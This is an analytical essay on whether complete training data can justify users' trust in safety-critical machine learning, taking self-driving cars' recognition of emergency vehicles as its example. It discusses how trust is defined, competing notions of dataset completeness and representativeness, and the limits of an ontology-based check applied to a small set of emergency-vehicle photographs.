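# Whether complete training data justifies users' trust in safety-critical machine learning

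## The claim that complete data justifies trust

A self-driving car must recognise ambulances, fire engines and police cars so that it can slow down, move over or stop for them. It usually does this with a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Engineers train the model on many labelled photographs of emergency vehicles until it identifies them correctly. Some engineers argue that if the examples cover every kind of emergency vehicle, and every condition of light, weather and traffic in which the car will meet one, people have good reason to trust the model, even though a mistake could kill someone.

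Cars already on the road get this task wrong. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of failures over several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, gives no cause in the letter, and missing training examples are only one possible cause, since a car can recognise an ambulance and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. But he insists that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", so any list of what a car will meet has to include them.

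Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to this task in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*. They propose that developers check a training set against a formal description of its domain before training a model, and they tried the check on a small collection of emergency-vehicle photographs. They hope that checking this early will establish trust "for the model, not individual predictions", so that no expert has to review each decision.

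They write cautiously that a dataset developers can show to be safe "can increase the trust of users". Increasing trust is weaker than justifying it, since a good advertisement can also increase trust. But people who stop reviewing a model's decisions need their trust in it to be justified, so the argument is useful only if it shows that complete data justifies trust.

Other work in safety engineering follows the same reasoning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats training data as, in effect, an encoding of the system's requirements. It lists techniques for arguing that the data are complete for the operational domain, the full range of conditions and inputs in which the model has to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also recommends checking completeness against a structured description of the domain,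 but criticizes existing descriptions for omitting how often conditions occur.

### Training data, test data and safety-critical use

Developers usually split their labelled examples into a training set and a test set. During training, software compares the model's answer for each photograph in the training set with the correct label and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make errors rarer. Developers then run the finished model on the test set, which they kept out of training, and use the share of correct answers to estimate how well the model will do on new photographs.

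In this argument, completeness means roughly that the training set has enough examples of every relevant kind of input. Scores come from a separate test set, so a model's score can be good when its training set is incomplete, and vice versa. Vonderhaar and colleagues point to developers who train and validate their models only on clear photographs. These models score well but perform worse when the camera delivers a blurred image.

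A use is safety-critical when a failure can kill, injure or do comparably serious harm, and engineers in such fields tolerate very few failures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists targets of no more than one failure in a hundred million driving hours for a road vehicle and less than one in a billion flight hours for a key aircraft component. At the time, the best models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, erred on about one image in a hundred, even when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. A model with that error rate would make about 360 errors an hour if a camera sent it ten images a second. Goldman and Tsotsos grant that many of these errors would do no harm and that other parts of the car could catch some of them. Errors per image are also a different measure from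 failures per hour. Even so, a score of 99% does very little to show whether a model meets these targets.

Vonderhaar and colleagues also object that accuracy hides the kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose ten of 1,000 street photographs contain an ambulance. A model that labels every photograph "no ambulance" is 99% accurate but misses all ten. Two other common scores separate the errors. Recall is the share of real ambulances that the model detects, and precision is the share of its ambulance detections that are correct. A model that detects an ambulance in every photograph has perfect recall but a precision of 1%. Anyone who reads the two scores together will spot both of these useless models, so this part of the case against metrics is weaker than Vonderhaar and colleagues make it sound. But all these scores are still averages over whichever photographs are in the test set, and none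 of them accounts for how much harm a missed ambulance could cause.

Explanations of single decisions were another candidate. An explanation method might colour the pixels that most influenced an answer, so that a person can see whether the model relied on the light bar or on the fire station in the background. Vonderhaar and colleagues think such explanations come too late, because they arrive after the decision and other software may act on the answer before anyone reads them. They also think explanations cover too little, since a sensible explanation for one photograph does not prove that the model will handle the next one properly. Letting the model decline to answer when its confidence is low also has problems, because a model can be confident and wrong, and a driver who suddenly has to take over may not react in time.

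Explanations may also lead people to trust models that do not deserve it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had people judge loan applications with advice from two models. One was right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%, because Sunny had randomised 40% of its training labels. Average trust rose from 2.98 on a five-point scale without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, and participants were more willing to accept even the less accurate model when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. The study had only 15 participants across four conditions, so these results are at most suggestive.

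### Trust, trustworthiness and justified trust

Research on trust in machines borrows heavily from research on trust between people. In *Trust in automation*, their 2004 review of the field, Lee and See report that the most widely used definition of trust is one that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. By this definition, a passenger who reads a book while the car deals with the siren behind it trusts the car more than one who keeps a hand near the brake, regardless of how either would answer a questionnaire.

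Lee and See define trust as an attitude that leads people to rely on a machine or not. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that research on automation usually uses the word "attitude", while research on people usually uses "willingness". Willingness fits better here because the argument about data is about letting people rely on a model without checking it. Trust in this section therefore means a user's willingness to rely on a model and accept the risk that it is wrong.

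Trustworthiness is a property of the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) ties it to a "contract", a statement of what the model is supposed to do. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it. The same model can be trustworthy for spotting fire engines by day and useless for spotting them in fog, so any judgment of its trustworthiness has to specify the contract. People sometimes trust untrustworthy models and reject trustworthy ones.

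Jacovi and Miller illustrate the gap with a sleek interface. A company with a large budget tends to produce both a good model and a sleek interface, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user trusts the model because of the interface, an engineer could secretly cripple the model without reducing that trust. Jacovi and Miller call such trust unwarranted. They define trust as warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the model can do would change the trust. They propose testing this by measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes much the same procedure as the typical test, in which researchers measure users' reliance.

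Trust in a model is justified when it rests on evidence of what the model can do and would fall if the model were worse. Trusting an excellent model because of its appearance is therefore unjustified, even though the user will come to no harm.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when the amount of trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. Writers often use "calibrated" and "warranted" to mean the same thing, but they differ. A user who trusts a model because of its attractive screen might by luck trust it exactly as much as it deserves, and that trust would be calibrated but not warranted. Another user's trust might fall whenever the model gets worse but always remain too high, and so never be calibrated.

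On the road, overtrust is a greater worry than distrust, though distrust also does harm (Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers). NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching. Investigators found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. In 211 of the 467 crashes they sorted into types, the car ran into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. They also blamed Tesla's weak checks on driver attention, so drivers' beliefs only partly explain the crashes.

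Trust also varies in what Lee and See call functional specificity. Specificity is high when a person trusts each function of a system separately, and low when the trust reflects the system as a whole. Trust "for the model, not individual predictions" has low specificity by design. Lee and See expect trust with high specificity to match a system's capability better at a particular moment. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise sets the goal that users recognise situations of high and low reliability and adapt to them, which a change in average trust does not achieve. Trust in the whole model is therefore safe only if the model is reliable enough even in the worst part of its domain, a demanding requirement that a model can fail despite high average reliability.

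### Where evidence about data fits

Jacovi and Miller divide the sources of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reaches its answers and agreeing with that method, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous exams. Because extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, it is warranted only if the test examples represent the cases the user will face, conditions don't drift much afterwards, and the score measures what the contract promises.

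A complete training set does not show how a model reaches its answers or how well it has performed. It is probably most like a medical school's syllabus. A patient would rightly worry about a doctor whose syllabus left out the heart, and would take some comfort in one that covered every disease, but even a complete syllabus does not show what a particular student learned. To judge that, the patient needs an exam result, or at least a general reason to think that students who follow this syllabus become competent.

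### The argument in five premises

In full, the argument that complete data justifies trust needs five premises:

1. Engineers can describe the model's operational domain.
2. They can show that a dataset covers that domain.
3. A model that learns from such a dataset is reliable across the domain, and developers can confirm that it is.
4. Users receive accurate information about the coverage.
5. Users' trust then moves by as much as that information merits.

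If all five premises hold, users who come to trust the model as a whole do so for a good reason and to the right degree. Vonderhaar and colleagues focus mostly on premises 1 and 2, offer a small experiment for premise 3, and then draw conclusions about user trust without studying any users.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the model, and their truth doesn't depend on what users know. Premise 1 already involves judgement. Vonderhaar and colleagues count tow trucks and mobile communications vehicles as emergency vehicles, and they concede that the boundaries of a domain are sometimes subjective. Premise 3 matters most because it links facts about the data to facts about the model. Sunny's bad loan model shows that this link can fail. Randomising 40% of the answers doesn't change which kinds of applicant the data contain, so a report that covered only the kinds of applicant would look the same for the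 good model and the bad one. Users who relied on that report alone would have no reason to trust the model less when it got worse, so their trust would fail the test for justified trust.

A defender can reply that a proper check of the data would include the answers. That deals with Sunny's case, but not with training mistakes that leave the data untouched, such as badly chosen settings, which Vonderhaar and colleagues themselves list as a separate thing to improve. Premise 3 therefore has to include confirmation, which means someone must test the model itself.

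Premises 4 and 5 concern the user. If passengers have never heard anything about an excellent model or its complete training data, the data do not justify their trust, whether it is high or low. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) goes further and argues that a perfectly safe system that no stakeholder understands produces either blind acceptance or blanket rejection. That is probably too strong, since people also adjust their trust as they use a system. But they learn little from use about a failure that occurs once in a hundred million hours, so they depend on what others tell them about such failures.

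Telling users that the data is complete is not enough either. A passenger who takes "complete" to mean "infallible" will overtrust the car even if the report is true, and another may ignore the report altogether. Technical knowledge does not reliably prevent overtrust. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

The user's half of the argument also depends on the model's half. If coverage does little for reliability, then information about coverage merits little trust, and users who react correctly will barely change how much they trust the model. Users whose trust does rise are like those swayed by a sleek interface. Well-funded developers tend to have both large, carefully documented datasets and good models, so the documentation would often accompany a reliable model without making it reliable. Researchers also cannot judge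 premise 5 by asking whether trust rose when users heard about the data. They first need to know how much it should have risen, which depends on how well premise 3 holds.

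## What makes a dataset complete

Premise 2 is that engineers can show that a dataset covers the operational domain. Completeness has to be judged by kinds of input, such as "ambulance in fog at night", because the dataset can't contain every possible input. Someone has to decide what the kinds are. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, mentions a model that accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has almost 158,000 digits.

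Suppose developers list the relevant kinds and judge that a model needs at least m(k) examples to learn kind k. If the dataset contains n(k) examples of that kind, it is complete when

n(k) ≥ m(k) for every relevant kind k in the operational domain.

This definition depends on judgements about where the domain ends, how finely to divide it, and how many examples are enough. Developers cannot settle these questions from the photographs alone. For example, they can make an incomplete dataset complete without adding any photographs by merging "ambulance in fog" and "ambulance in rain" into "ambulance in bad weather".

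A complete dataset also has to cover combinations of features. If a team distinguishes six types of emergency vehicle, four types of weather, three levels of light and three levels of traffic, six photographs could show each of these at least once but cover only six of the 216 combinations. Ashmore and colleagues include combinations in their definition of completeness. They call a set of animal photographs incomplete if the type of animal is too closely correlated with the background, even if every animal and every background appears somewhere.

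### Missing values and missing situations

In database work, "complete" usually means that the records have no blanks. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) quotes a standard definition of completeness, the degree to which data have "values for all expected attributes and related entity instances". By the usual reading, a table of patients is incomplete if some ages are missing. A collection of ambulance photographs is complete if each one has its label, time and place, even if they were all taken at noon in July.

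Complete training data can justify users' trust only if "complete" means that no kind of situation is missing. If the data has no examples of ambulances in fog, a label on every sunny photograph does not help a passenger whose car meets one.

The international standard on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259-2 (*Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, 2024), measures completeness mostly by counting blanks. It lists completeness among the "inherent" characteristics of data and puts representativeness, balance, diversity and relevance in a separate group of "additional" ones. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's five measures of completeness. Four of them count blanks, whether in single values, columns, whole records or labels. The fifth, value occurrence completeness,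 compares how often each value occurs with how often it should occur.

Jung and colleagues wrote software for these measures and tried it on a table of hospital data with 1,000 rows. They damaged parts of the table in six ways: deleting cells, emptying whole records, adding misspellings, swapping values within a column, pushing numbers out of range and changing units. The measures that count blanks fell when cells were deleted or records emptied, and did not change in the other four cases. Value occurrence completeness fell in all six.

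This fifth measure comes closest to measuring coverage, but it requires an estimate of how often each value should occur. In the experiment, the software estimated this from the undamaged part of the same table. If the whole table had lacked some kind of patient, the estimates would have left out that kind too, and the score would not have fallen.

The standard also has a measure of representativeness, which Jung and colleagues say cannot be automated because it needs expert judgement. But software can count the blanks in any dataset without any information about the world outside it. A developer can therefore truthfully report a completeness score of 100% for a dataset that has no examples of fog. The EU AI Act uses the word "complete" in its data requirements for high-risk systems, so the ambiguity could matter in law.

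Other sources define completeness differently. Open Risk Manual's *Data Completeness* distinguishes column completeness, which is about blank values, from population completeness, which compares the data with a reference population. *On the Fairness of Quality-based Data Markets* (2018) combines both in one score, a weighted sum of shortfalls in the number of records, the attributes recorded and the values filled in. A table with no blanks can therefore score fairly well despite having too few records. In medicine, *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) includes coverage in "representativeness", along with variety, dataset size and balance between classes. A medical team that calls its data representative may therefore mean much the same thing as an aviation team that calls its data complete.

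### Representativeness, balance and other properties

Completeness is easy to confuse with five other properties of a dataset.

| Property | What it requires | An ambulance dataset that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Enough examples of every relevant kind of input | No photographs taken in fog |
| Representativeness | Each kind has the same share of the dataset as of the operational domain | Half the photographs show fog, which the car rarely meets |
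| Balance | Each class (each answer the model can give) has a similar number of examples | Ten ambulances in 1,000 photographs |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Annotators labelled some delivery vans as ambulances |
| Relevance | The examples fit the intended use | Only German ambulances, for a car that will drive in Britain |
| Size | The total number of examples is large | 200 photographs |

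A dataset can have most of these properties and still be incomplete. For example, a dataset of a million correctly labelled British photographs, half with an ambulance and half without, would be large, accurate, relevant and balanced, but it would be incomplete if none were taken in fog.

Ashmore and colleagues require data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They describe balance as an internal property because an engineer can check it by counting the examples in each class. Completeness is external because checking it means comparing the dataset with the intended domain. They do not list representativeness separately, but their version of completeness partly covers it because it includes "suitable distributions" of features.

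The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, distinguishes completeness from representativeness. In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks developers to review the completeness of their data against the system's requirements and defined operational domain. Data are representative if the developers sampled them independently and "according to the right distribution". Accuracy is a separate requirement that covers sensor errors and wrong labels.

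Completeness and representativeness can conflict even within EASA's guidance. One completeness check it suggests is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and look for empty spaces and dense clusters, since the points should fill the plot evenly. But if most flights take place in clear weather, representative data will have a dense cluster of clear-weather points. A developer who thins out that cluster to make the data more complete also makes it less representative.

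The concept paper is guidance, not law, but binding rules may follow. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

### A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 encounters

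A dataset can be representative and still be incomplete. Suppose one in every 100,000 encounters on the road involves a particular hazard, such as an ambulance lying on its side. Developers record 50,000 encounters at random, so the dataset is as representative as they can make it. The probability that it contains no overturned ambulances is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61%.

Suppose that a model needs 500 examples to learn to recognise an overturned ambulance. Developers would have to record about 50 million encounters to expect that many in a representative dataset. They could instead photograph 500 staged examples and add them to the 50,000 photographs they already have. The dataset would then have enough examples of the hazard, but the hazard would make up about 1% of it, roughly 1,000 times its real share.

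For rare hazards, a dataset of practical size can be complete or representative, but usually not both. This problem is worse in safety-critical uses, where the failures that matter most are often rare.

### What training needs and what testing needs

For training, completeness matters more than representativeness. A model is unlikely to learn to recognise an overturned ambulance from one example or none, even if that number accurately reflects how rare overturned ambulances are.

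Adding extra examples of a rare hazard can also make a model overestimate how common the hazard is. Suppose an overturned ambulance is ten times as likely as ordinary traffic to produce a particular blurred camera image. In real traffic, the odds that the image shows an overturned ambulance are still only about 1 to 10,000, because the hazard is so rare, but in the enriched dataset they are 1 to 10. A model that learned its odds from that dataset could brake for ordinary traffic far too often. To correct for this, developers need to know how far the training set departs from the real proportions. They can then, for instance, give each staged photograph less weight during training, although Ashmore and colleagues warn that such weighting can fail for deep networks that train for a long time.

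Testing is different because developers need enough photographs of overturned ambulances to find out whether the model recognises them, but also need the real proportions to find out how often it will fail on the road. Suppose a model misses every overturned ambulance and gets one in 1,000 other encounters wrong. Its error rate in real traffic would be about 0.1%. On a test set built like the enriched dataset, with 500 overturned ambulances among 50,500 encounters, it would make about 550 errors, a rate of 1.1%, which is about eleven times the real rate. A representative test set of 50,000 encounters would probably contain no overturned ambulances, so it would not reveal the model's worst failure.

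Developers can get both answers if they keep them apart. They measure the error rate e(k) on enough examples of each kind, and then weight it by the share p(k) of that kind in real use:

overall error rate = sum over all kinds k of p(k) × e(k).

The shares might come from traffic records instead of the test set. The examples within each kind still have to resemble what the car will meet, which is hard to guarantee because some examples are easier to collect than others. But this method lets developers test on a complete set without pretending that it is representative.

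Published guidance differs on which datasets must be complete and which must be representative. EASA wants the training, validation and test sets to be both. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of a model while they are building it. In the overturned-ambulance example, each set would need about 50 million encounters to be both complete and representative. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) requires the training set to be representative, but accepts differences if developers justify them and assess their effects. That exception would allow the 500 staged photographs.

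The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) considers requiring only the test set to be representative. It was written for a group of engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, and it calls this option "still very controversial" within the group. The objection is that developers might then discover a weak training set late and at great expense, and that the process would lose one layer of checking. These are good reasons to check the training data before training, but not to check it for representativeness in particular. A check for completeness would also catch weak training sets early, and would be more likely to catch those that lack a rare hazard.

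### Disputed, changing and unnamed cases

Some domains have disputed boundaries. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If annotators disagree, the number of examples of each kind depends on who did the labelling. Developers can mostly avoid this problem by treating such people as a separate kind and collecting enough pictures of them. Disputes about whether something belongs in the domain at all are harder. Vonderhaar and colleagues count tow trucks as emergency vehicles. A team that didn't could truthfully call its data complete even if it contained no tow trucks, so a claim of completeness means little to anyone who can't see the list of kinds it is based on.

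Ashmore and colleagues count a fly on a car's camera lens as part of the operational domain, because it comes from the environment. They put a cracked lens in a separate "failure domain", which contains inputs the model may receive when another part of the system breaks. An "adversarial domain" contains inputs from an attacker. A dataset can cover the operational domain completely and include nothing from the other two, though a passenger would want the car to cope with all three.

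A dataset is complete only for a particular place and period, because domains change. EASA considers a model approved for one airport that an operator wants to use at another. The dataset may not be complete for the new airport, so EASA expects the developer to re-examine the boundaries of the domain and collect data to match. This works when someone applies for a new approval. But if a city repaints its ambulances, nobody applies for one, and a dataset that covered the city's emergency vehicles last year may not cover them now.

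The hardest case for the definition is a rare situation that no one has thought of. Engineers can check a dataset only against the kinds of situation that someone has listed, so it can pass every check without a single example of this one. The word "relevant" in the definition obscures the problem because it doesn't distinguish the listed kinds from the kinds that the car will actually meet, which the dataset must cover for the trust argument to hold.

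Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey the species in a forest. Delseny and colleagues point to the rarefaction curve, which ecologists use to track how many species they have found as the survey goes on. When the curve flattens, further searching is turning up few new species. Developers could track new kinds of traffic situation in the same way, provided that someone recognises a new kind when they see it.

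Such a curve would reveal only some gaps. Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each of which occurs once in 100,000 encounters. A random sample of 50,000 encounters would miss about 607 of them, so about one new encounter in 165 would bring a new hazard. The curve would still be climbing, and developers would know that they had more to find. But if only one such hazard existed, the curve would probably be flat and the hazard would still be missing from the sample. A flat curve is good evidence that unseen situations are rare in total. Where an error can kill, developers also need to know how bad those situations are, which the curve doesn't measure.

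### Closed and open domains

These difficulties shrink when the domain is closed, meaning that the model takes a few numerical inputs with known limits. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, gives the example of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Engineers want a model that completely reproduces the system's lookup tables, which have a finite number of entries.

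A table with five inputs, each with 30 possible values, would have 24.3 million entries. Developers could train a model on every entry and then check its answer for each one. Because no entry would be missing, they would not need to worry about whether the training data were representative, or use a separate test set to estimate how the model handles new entries. The real numbers could still fall between two entries, a sensor could report the wrong position, or the table itself could recommend a bad manoeuvre. But for a domain like this, premise 2 can be very nearly true.

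Photographs of streets are at the other extreme. EASA notes that it is impossible to codify all possible backgrounds in images, so nobody can list every kind of image a camera on an open road might capture. Some image domains fall in between. Delseny and colleagues give the example of nearly 90,000 mammograms from a project on early detection of breast cancer. They all show the same part of the body, and staff followed a strict procedure in taking them. Most of the variation comes from the patient's age, genetics, body size and hormones, and from whether she has cancer. Developers can divide the images by factors like these and correct some of the collection bias.

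Delseny and colleagues call representativeness uncertain at best and in some cases impossible to achieve, and they give image classification in an open environment as an example. Developers can't show that a sample matches a population whose make-up is unknown, and nobody knows the make-up of everything a car's camera will see. Delseny and colleagues also ask whether data quality and representativeness are both essential for using a machine-learning model in a critical system, but they leave the question open.

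Developers cannot prove that a dataset is representative, but they can take steps to manage the risk. They can restrict the domain severely, for instance to one route in daylight. They can add other safeguards, such as redundant components and monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. They can also look for evidence that the dataset is unrepresentative, which can be found in some cases.

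A regulator could more workably require developers to search for differences between the proportions in their data and those in the real world, report the differences they find and say which real proportions they don't know. Requiring proof of representativeness would in effect ban camera-based models from open roads, while ignoring representativeness would leave the regulator no basis for turning test results into a failure rate. Developers need to be just as cautious about claiming completeness in an open domain. They can show at most that a dataset has enough examples of every kind on a stated list, for a stated place and period, so passengers still depend on how good the list is.

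## Checking a training set against a description of its domain

Developers can check whether a training set is complete only against a list of the kinds of things it should cover. Vonderhaar and colleagues wrote such a list for emergency vehicles, compared three sets of photographs with it and trained a model on each set. The study is small, but it is a useful test of premises 1 and 2 because it goes from a description of the domain to working models.

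### Describing emergency vehicles

The list is an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. The simplest relation is "is a", which can record that a fire engine is a fire truck and that a fire truck is a fire vehicle. From these two statements a computer can infer that a fire engine is a fire vehicle, so a search for fire vehicles can also return fire engines. A list with only this relation is a taxonomy. An ontology has other relations too, such as "has part", which can record that a fire engine has a ladder. Software stores each statement as a triple of subject, relation and object.

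Vonderhaar and colleagues started from KBpedia, a public database that combines seven others, including Wikipedia and Wikidata. KBpedia had broad categories such as "ambulance" but lacked finer ones such as "rapid organ recovery ambulance", so they took those from Wikipedia. Their ontology has six main types: medical vehicles, fire vehicles, police vehicles, rescue vehicles, mobile communications vehicles and tow trucks.

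A second ontology describes image quality. They assembled it from academic papers because KBpedia didn't cover the subject and they found no existing ontology that did. It has eight properties: four kinds of blur (from poor focus, air turbulence, haze and motion), contrast, illumination, resolution, and occlusion, which is how much of the vehicle is hidden behind something else. Each property has two to four levels. Occlusion, for example, can be none, low, medium or high.

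Some of the boundaries between levels come from fields far from driving. "Low resolution" means 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels, a range from a study of endoscopy images. The boundary between night and day, 1,000 lux, comes from research on how much light children get outdoors. These figures may be sensible for a car, but they do not come from measurements of what a car's camera records. The scale for occlusion stops at 80%, so it does not cover an ambulance almost entirely hidden behind a bus.

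The domain description also omits rain and snow. Vonderhaar and colleagues say that both, along with reflections, would be useful to add. Premise 1 therefore holds only in part here. Engineers could describe the domain in enough detail to check photographs against it, but they left out some of the most common weather that cars encounter.

### From photographs to counts

The team collected 504 photographs for each dataset through Google Images. Few of these were blurred, foggy or dim, so the team used software to add most of the defects to clear pictures. This gave them exact control over the level of each defect, but most of the fog in the training data was therefore simulated.

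They then labelled every vehicle and every image property by hand and converted the labels into triples, such as "this image contains a tow truck". The triples form a knowledge graph, which has the same structure as an ontology but contains particular things, here individual photographs. They could use SPARQL, a query language, to find how many images contained a tow truck, or how many had dense haze, and compare the counts with the numbers they had intended.

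Vonderhaar and colleagues intended to include 84 images of each vehicle type, but queries on the full dataset returned 103 for medical vehicles, 93 for fire vehicles, 92 for police vehicles and 84 for each of the others. The counts add up to 540 because some photographs showed more than one type. The researchers had at first welcomed these photographs as a source of diversity, and noticed only from the counts that they had skewed the proportions. This supports the method, since it revealed an imbalance missed by people who had set out to build an equal dataset.

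However, the team assumed the equal shares. The real mix of emergency vehicles varies from city to city, and the team didn't measure it because they considered that outside the scope of the study. They define completeness to include real-world proportions, but they checked something closer to balance.

They also set no minimum number of examples. The full dataset passed even though it had only 20 hazy images and one low-resolution image, compared with at least 84 images of every vehicle type. For image quality, the team in practice set m(k), the number of examples a kind needs, to one. Checks of this sort can reliably find a kind with no examples, but they can't find a kind with too few until someone decides how many are enough.

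### Three detectors

Vonderhaar and colleagues trained three detectors: one on the full dataset, one on a dataset without tow trucks, and one on a dataset without haze. They used YOLOv8, a widely used family of models that locate and label the objects in a picture in a single pass. The team then tested the detectors on a special set of 15 images with 16 tow trucks and 15 images with haze.

| Training set | Tow trucks identified | Hazy images labelled correctly | Overall precision | Overall recall |
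| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 15 of 16 | 10 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| No tow trucks | 0 of 16 | – | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| No haze | – | 6 of 15 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The tow-truck result is dramatic but almost inevitable. A detector assigns labels from its training data, so one trained without the label "tow truck" has practically no way to assign it. The result still confirms that such a gap matters, because a car with this detector would not recognise a tow truck at the roadside.

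The haze comparison is more informative because the detector trained without hazy images had still learned all six vehicle labels. It got four fewer images right than the full-data detector. Both were tested on the same 15 images, so in the case most favourable to the method, the full-data detector got right every image the other did, plus four more. Even then, if the detectors were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. The difference is in the expected direction, but 15 images are too few to establish it.

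Vonderhaar and colleagues think the difference was small because the full dataset had too few hazy images. That is plausible, and a study they describe supports the idea that broader data helps. In that study, models trained only on clear pictures did well only on clear pictures, models trained on one kind of distortion did poorly on other kinds, and models trained on a mixture did well on clear, noisy and blurred pictures. But if the full dataset had too few hazy images, it passed the check without being complete.

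Each dataset in the experiment was supposed to have 504 images, so that the detectors would differ only in the kind of image they lacked. But for the dataset without tow trucks, the team's counts for each image property add up to only about 492, and none of those images has low resolution. The dataset therefore had a second, unplanned gap. This can hardly have changed the results, since the full set had only one low-resolution image, but it shows how easily a dataset loses a kind of image that was already rare.

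The check passed the full dataset, but the detector trained on it was unfit for use in any car. It found 59% of the vehicles, and 59% of its detections were wrong. The detector trained without haze had much higher precision and a better F1 score, a common average of precision and recall (about 0.57 against 0.48). This comparison is probably unfair, because the labelling software splits each dataset into its own training and test parts, so the haze-free detector was probably scored on haze-free pictures. Vonderhaar and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the small datasets and say that overall performance was not their priority.

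No users took part in the study, so it contains no evidence about trust. Vonderhaar and colleagues say in one place that the counts are meant to let a user trust that the model "had the opportunity to learn those features". This claim is more modest than their conclusions, and it is about as much as a check of the data can show.

### Counting combinations

The queries counted vehicle types and image properties separately, so the counts would have been the same even if all 20 hazy images had shown fire engines. Vonderhaar and colleagues write that each class of vehicle should have examples of each type of defect, but the full dataset cannot meet that standard at every level. It has only one low-resolution image, so most vehicle types have no low-resolution example.

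Software testers have a measure for this, called combinatorial or t-way coverage. They describe each input by a set of factors, such as vehicle type, haze and illumination, and each factor has several possible values. A t-way combination is a particular choice of values for t of the factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) gives the example of a dataset about the condition of used cars, where "150,000 miles", "20 years old" and "168 days since last inspection" form a 3-way combination. The coverage of a dataset D is the share of possible combinations that appear in it:

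coverage of D = (number of different t-way combinations in D) ÷ (number of valid t-way combinations in the domain).

Only valid combinations count, so testers leave out any that cannot occur.

The emergency-vehicle scheme has nine factors. Vehicle type has 6 values, and the eight image properties have 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3. If every combination is valid, the number of complete descriptions of an image is

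6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 34,992.

A set of 504 images can contain at most about 1.4% of the 34,992 possible combinations, or 1.5% if photographs with two types of vehicle count twice. Requiring every combination would be unreasonable, since many would hardly ever occur and a good model should cope with some it has never seen. Testers usually ask for pairs or triples of values instead. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that nearly all failures in ordinary software come from interactions among a small number of components. Learned models may not follow the same pattern, but pairs are at least a practical place to start.

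The scheme has only 395 possible pairs of values, and each photograph contains 36 of them. The 504 photographs could easily cover every pair, but pairs that include a rare value can still be missing. Low resolution can pair with 27 values of the other factors, but only one image has low resolution. If that image shows one type of vehicle, it covers 8 of those pairs and 19 are missing. Three images have medium resolution, and together they can cover at most 23 of the 27 pairs for that value.

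| Values combined (t) | Possible combinations | Combinations in one image | Coverage of the full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 395 | 36 | at most 94% |
| 9 | 34,992 | 1 | at most about 1.4% |

The true figure for pairs is probably well below 94%. Only nine images had dense haze and six had strong motion blur, and many of the pairs combine two such rare defects, which would both have to appear in the same photograph. The knowledge graph records all the labels of each image, so the team could have counted the pairs with slightly longer queries.

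The same dataset can be 100% complete or about 1% complete, depending on t, the number of values its developers combine. A claim of completeness should therefore state both t and the list of factors.

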